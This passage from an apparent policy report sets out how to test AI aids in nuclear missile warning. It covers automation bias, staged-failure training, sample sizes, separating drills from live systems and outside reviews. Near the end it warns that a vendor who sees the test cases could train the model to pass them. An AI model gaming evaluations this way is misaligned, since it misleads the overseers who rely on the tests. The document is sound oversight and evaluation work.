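Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks which show that people using an AI can be less or more accurate than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, people were correct 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, an officer may add much more to the aid when looking at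 a raw satellite image than when following hundreds of tracks.

An update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and read. As before, people did better with AI than without it, here by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI did separate parts of the job, which gives some support to letting the aid check sensors while people judge intent.

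These averages can hide the most important failure in missile warning, because a crew could improve on a thousand ordinary tracks and still do much worse on the one alarm where the aid is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a study of radiologists whose accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. A test has to include wrong advice on purpose, because a good aid will rarely give wrong advice on its own.

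### What to measure

The tester writes some scenarios with an attack and some without, and makes the aid right in some and wrong in others. Each officer judges the scenario, sees the aid's output and judges again. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, shows why the first judgment is necessary. In a trip-planning experiment, people given wrong advice seemed to do worse on more complex tasks, but most of that difference disappeared once Liu accounted for how well they had done before seeing the advice.

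| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings accepted | Share of false warnings that the officer reports as probable attacks | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| True warnings rejected | Share of real attacks that the officer reports as false alarms | 3 of 60, or 5% |
| Error in the stated chance | Officer's figure divided by the right one | 90 in 1,000 against 9 in 1,000, or ten times too high |
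| Doubts that survive | Hedges and contrary facts in the briefing, divided by those in the log | 2 of 8, or 25% |
| Time taken | First sensor report to finished assessment, including time spent correcting the aid | 2 min 40 s |

The tester should report the first two measures separately for right and wrong advice, and always show both sets of results side by side, because a crew that dismissed every alarm would accept no false warnings but miss every attack. Liu found a milder form of this tradeoff in an experiment on judging art, where the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

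The third measure is a ratio because a difference would make large errors look small. An officer who says 9 per cent when the right answer is 0.9 is about eight percentage points out, but thinks an attack is ten times as likely as it is. The tester knows the right figure in an invented scenario because the tester chose the base rate and the sensors' error rates. When officers identify objects and someone later establishes what each one was, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An officer who says an object is 90 per cent likely to be a missile scores 0.01 if it is one and 0.81 if it isn't, so lower scores are better.

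The fourth measure is the most direct test of whether an aid preserves doubt. The log for the worked alarm contains eight doubts:

- The launches are only "possible".
- Low sun and high cloud have fooled the satellite before.
- The radar can't detect anything yet.
- The second satellite is off.
- Only about 9 in 1,000 such alarms would be attacks.
- That figure depends heavily on the base rate.
- It makes no allowance for the cloud.
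- The enemy announced its exercise last month.

The bad summary of that log kept two of these eight, the word "possible" and the radar's earliest time, so it scores 25 per cent. The better summary kept all eight. The tester should keep counting as the warning moves up the chain, because a doubt in the written summary may be left out of a telephone call. After the briefing, the tester can ask the commander what might be wrong with the warning and count how many of the eight the commander mentions.

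A questionnaire about trust can't replace these measures. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found only a modest correlation between how much people said they trusted an aid and how often they followed it.

### Fair comparisons and realistic conditions

The test needs at least three groups: one with no aid, one with the aid, and one that gets the same advice but believes it came from a human analyst. The Petrov-style experiment didn't include the third group. If officers make the same mistakes when they think the advice came from an analyst, teaching them about AI won't help much. The command should instead change the procedure, for example by having officers record their own view before they receive any advice.

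The working conditions matter as much as the groups. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends tests as close to real use as possible, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. In a warning centre, that means testing at the end of a night shift, with telephones ringing. Some scenarios should be set in a calm week and others in a crisis, since officers probably find false alarms more believable when they already fear an attack. Commanders need a separate test in which they hear only a thirty-second briefing.

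Real attacks are also far rarer than any test can make them, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A test in which half the alarms are attacks will therefore probably understate how many true warnings a crew would reject. Including many routine tracks and harmless launches reduces the problem but makes the test longer.

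### How many people and trials

Suppose a command wants to detect a difference as large as the one in the Petrov-style experiment, with launch rates of about 9 and 31 per cent. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.09, p₂ is 0.31 and p is their average, 0.20. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. The top of the fraction is about 2.45 and the bottom is 0.0484, so each group needs about 51 people, or 153 for three groups.

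Tests need far more people to detect smaller effects. Detecting a rise from 9 to 15 per cent, for example, takes about 460 people per group, which is more than a warning centre is likely to have.

Testing each officer many times adds less information than the number of trials suggests, because an officer who trusts the aid too readily can make the same mistake in every trial. Suppose twenty officers each judge twenty false warnings, for a total of 400 judgments. If the correlation between two judgments by the same officer is 0.2, the 400 judgments provide only as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 83, independent ones. Having every officer work both with and without the aid, on different scenarios and in random order, recovers some of the lost precision.

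A perfect score in a small test is also weak evidence that mistakes are rare. If officers wrongly accepted 5 per cent of false warnings, they would still have a nearly 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 60 independent trials (0.95^60). Sixty clean trials are therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the rate, so showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300.

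*When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at civil nuclear plants. A numerical limit would at least make governments say how much risk they accept, but the same arithmetic makes it hard to verify that a system meets the limit. Proving by direct trial that the chance per alarm is below one in a million would take about three million alarms without a mistake. Engineers would instead have to calculate the chance from the failure rates of separate parts, and nobody can measure how a frightened president behaves.

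### Training with staged failures

Letting people see an aid fail may keep them from trusting it too much. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites research in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could fail. The Petrov-style experiment also suggested this effect.

Trattner's model suggests why warnings wear off. It treats a stated error rate as if it were a certain number of past results, which later experience gradually outweighs:

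perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + correct outputs seen) / (k + outputs seen)

Suppose an instructor tells a crew that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and the crew gives this as much weight as 20 results (k = 20). After 180 correct outputs in a row, the crew would estimate the aid's accuracy at (18 + 180) / 200, or 99 per cent. Trattner has so far only simulated the model, but it fits the finding that people grow careless with reliable machines.

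Staged failures seem to prepare users mainly for the kind of failure they practise. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced these failures later overlooked fewer unflagged problems, but they followed wrong diagnoses just as often as the others. A crew should therefore practise both with an aid that stays silent during a real launch and with one that confidently reports a false launch. The study was small, so the lack of an effect on wrong diagnoses is far from certain.

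Research on airline pilots gives another reason to vary the exercises. Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2013 that pilots handled stalls and engine failures well when these occurred as they had in training, but much less consistently when the same events surprised them. If every staged failure is a high-confidence report of five missiles on a cloudy morning, officers will learn to recognise that scenario as an exercise.

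Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that training does not eliminate automation bias, but the experiments with staged failures suggest that the right kind can reduce it. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but they made as many mistakes as before when the AI was wrong. A course may therefore leave officers feeling better informed without reducing their errors.

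### How long training lasts

Nobody has measured how long the effect of a staged failure lasts in a warning crew. The nearest evidence comes from misinformation research, in which "inoculation" means showing people weakened examples of a trick so that they recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a finding that the protection weakens after about 13 days without a reminder, and Trattner's review describes effects fading within weeks or months. The effects of teaching people rules may last longer than those of warning them. Trattner also cites evidence that lessons on how to assess claims about medical treatments still helped people a year later.

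A command could start with a staged failure every two weeks and lengthen the interval only if officers keep checking. It should also teach a few rules that apply to any alarm, such as asking whether a sensor that has reported nothing could have detected anything yet.

Crews also need regular practice without the aid, because a crew that always uses it may slowly lose the skill needed to overrule it. Trattner describes research in which school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had never used one.

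### The risk of teaching blanket distrust

After enough staged failures, officers might ignore the aid when it correctly reports an attack, a possibility that the Petrov-style experiment left open.

Some people are more likely than others to overreact to an aid's errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people lost more trust after an error if they believed that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced doctors also relied less on the AI, which protected them from its mistakes but may have led them to reject good advice.

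Exercises should stage the aid's successes as well as its failures. In some, the officer's first view should be wrong and the aid right, for example when a real launch looks like sunlight on cloud. Instructors should score officers on both kinds of exercise and explain what caused each of the aid's failures. An officer who knows, for example, that the aid fails when the sun is low over the missile fields has a reason to doubt it then and believe it at other times.

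### Keeping exercises off live screens

Staged alarms risk repeating the mistake of November 1979, when simulated attack data reached NORAD's live displays. Separating test computers from live ones isn't enough, because people can still mistake a drill for a real attack. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded missile warning over the telephone. The recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". One employee believed it and sent a real alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Federal investigators found that the alert software used much the same screens and prompts for tests as for real warnings.

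A warning centre should not add fake warnings to real data on live shifts, because other command posts may react before anyone reveals the test. In June 1980, false data sent bomber crews running to their aircraft within minutes. Similar tests work well at airports, where software adds pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test.

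Some rules would make accidents much less likely:

- Run exercises on separate computers. These may receive a copy of live data over a one-way link, built so that nothing can travel back.
- Give exercise messages a format that the live software cannot read, and check this on a disconnected copy of the live system.
- Train people who are off duty, in another room, with a coloured border on every screen.
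- Write scripts that never contain phrases such as "this is not a drill", and start and end every call with the word "exercise".
- Agree on a phrase for a genuine emergency during an exercise. British forces use "no duff".

Officers will then always know that they are in an exercise, which makes it less realistic. They still shouldn't know whether the scenario contains an attack or whether the aid is right. This is enough to test their judgment, but not how well they would cope with the stress of a real warning.

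### After the aid enters service

The command should log each officer's first view, the aid's output, the final assessment and, when it is known, what happened. A count of overrides alone is hard to interpret, since officers may override an aid less often because it has improved.

It is more useful to compare how often officers accept the aid's answers with how often those answers are correct. Suppose the aid identifies objects correctly 90 per cent of the time and officers accept 95 per cent of its answers. Of every 100 answers, ten are wrong and officers reject only five, so they accept at least half of the aid's mistakes. If acceptance keeps rising while accuracy stays the same, officers are probably checking less, and the command should run more staged failures.

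Model updates are especially risky because people carry old habits over to the new version. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the share of good advice dropped without warning from 80 to 20 per cent. People made good final choices 70 per cent of the time before the change, 21 per cent in the next five trials and 33 per cent in the five after that, although the moves they chose before seeing the advice were no worse. A crew facing a real alarm won't get ten trials to adapt. Telling people how they are doing may not be enough to help them adjust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback on their results, but their trust still didn't follow the aid's changing reliability.

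The command should therefore not put an update into use until it has rerun its stored logs through the new version, checked how many doubts that version preserves, and repeated a smaller version of the test with officers. The vendor shouldn't see the test cases, because the model may then be trained to pass them. The command should keep the old version available so that it can switch back.

### Outside reviews

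The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard framework covering false output from AI, over-reliance by operators, and cyberattacks. It also recommends simulated attacks on the software and its operators together, which makes sense because a hacker may find it easier to fool a tired officer than to break into a satellite link. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Strategic Command would implement the framework. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it plans to use these tools and may want them to pass, so someone outside the command should check its results.

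The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, promotes a broader check called a fail-safe review. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* defines this as a periodic and comprehensive search for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Congress ordered an independent American review in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024. According to NTI, it was the first in more than 30 years.

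NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. It argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them, but that both assumptions may fail for AI. The case for such reviews is strong, but a review once in a generation can't keep up with software that may change every month. Reviewers would do more good by checking whether the command retests after each update than by certifying one version of a model.

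The idea has international support. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with NTI and three other groups, urges every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, including those against false warning. Its signatories include a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former head of India's nuclear forces and the president of a Chinese think tank. A country can review its own systems without a treaty or inspections, which makes this easier than most nuclear diplomacy but leaves other countries unable to tell how good the review was.

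The network's 2026 workshop on bias, which Pogrebna and Paul describe, tried out a possible format for testing leaders. Groups went through the same simulated crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also had software that flagged points where bias might arise but made no recommendations. The workshop collected participants' reflections but no scores, and every group did the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice. A command could use the format to test the people who would be on the call in a real crisis if it used a different crisis in each round, a random order and the measures above.

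### An acceptance checklist

The command should set its pass marks before testing starts, because people who have already paid for the software tend to accept a result that falls just short. If a test is too small to show whether the aid passed, the command should count it as a failure.

| Requirement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The aid does only the tasks in its contract | It recommends a response or guesses at intent when an officer asks |
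| The chance of attack comes from a visible calculation | Nobody can name who set the base rate, or changing it leaves the figure the same |
| Scores for objects match results on launches not used in development | Of objects scored at 90%, fewer than 85% or more than 95% are missiles |
| Crews accept no more false warnings with the aid than without it | Acceptance rises when the aid is wrong, even if average accuracy improves |
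| Crews reject no more true warnings with the aid than without it | Staged failures reduce false acceptances but increase missed attacks |
| Doubts reach the commander | After the briefing, the commander can't say which sensors have yet to report |
| Officers can check the evidence in time | Opening the raw image takes longer than the assessment allows |
| Officers record a view before they see the score | They fill in the field afterwards, or copy the aid's wording |
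| Reports go up on time | Crews meet the three-minute limit only by skipping checks |
| Crews can work without the aid | Their unaided results get worse from one exercise to the next |
| Exercise data cannot reach live systems | The disconnected copy of the live software displays an exercise message |
| Every update goes through the tests again | The command learns of a change after the vendor has installed it |
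| An outsider can reconstruct any alarm | The log omits what was on the officer's screen at the time |
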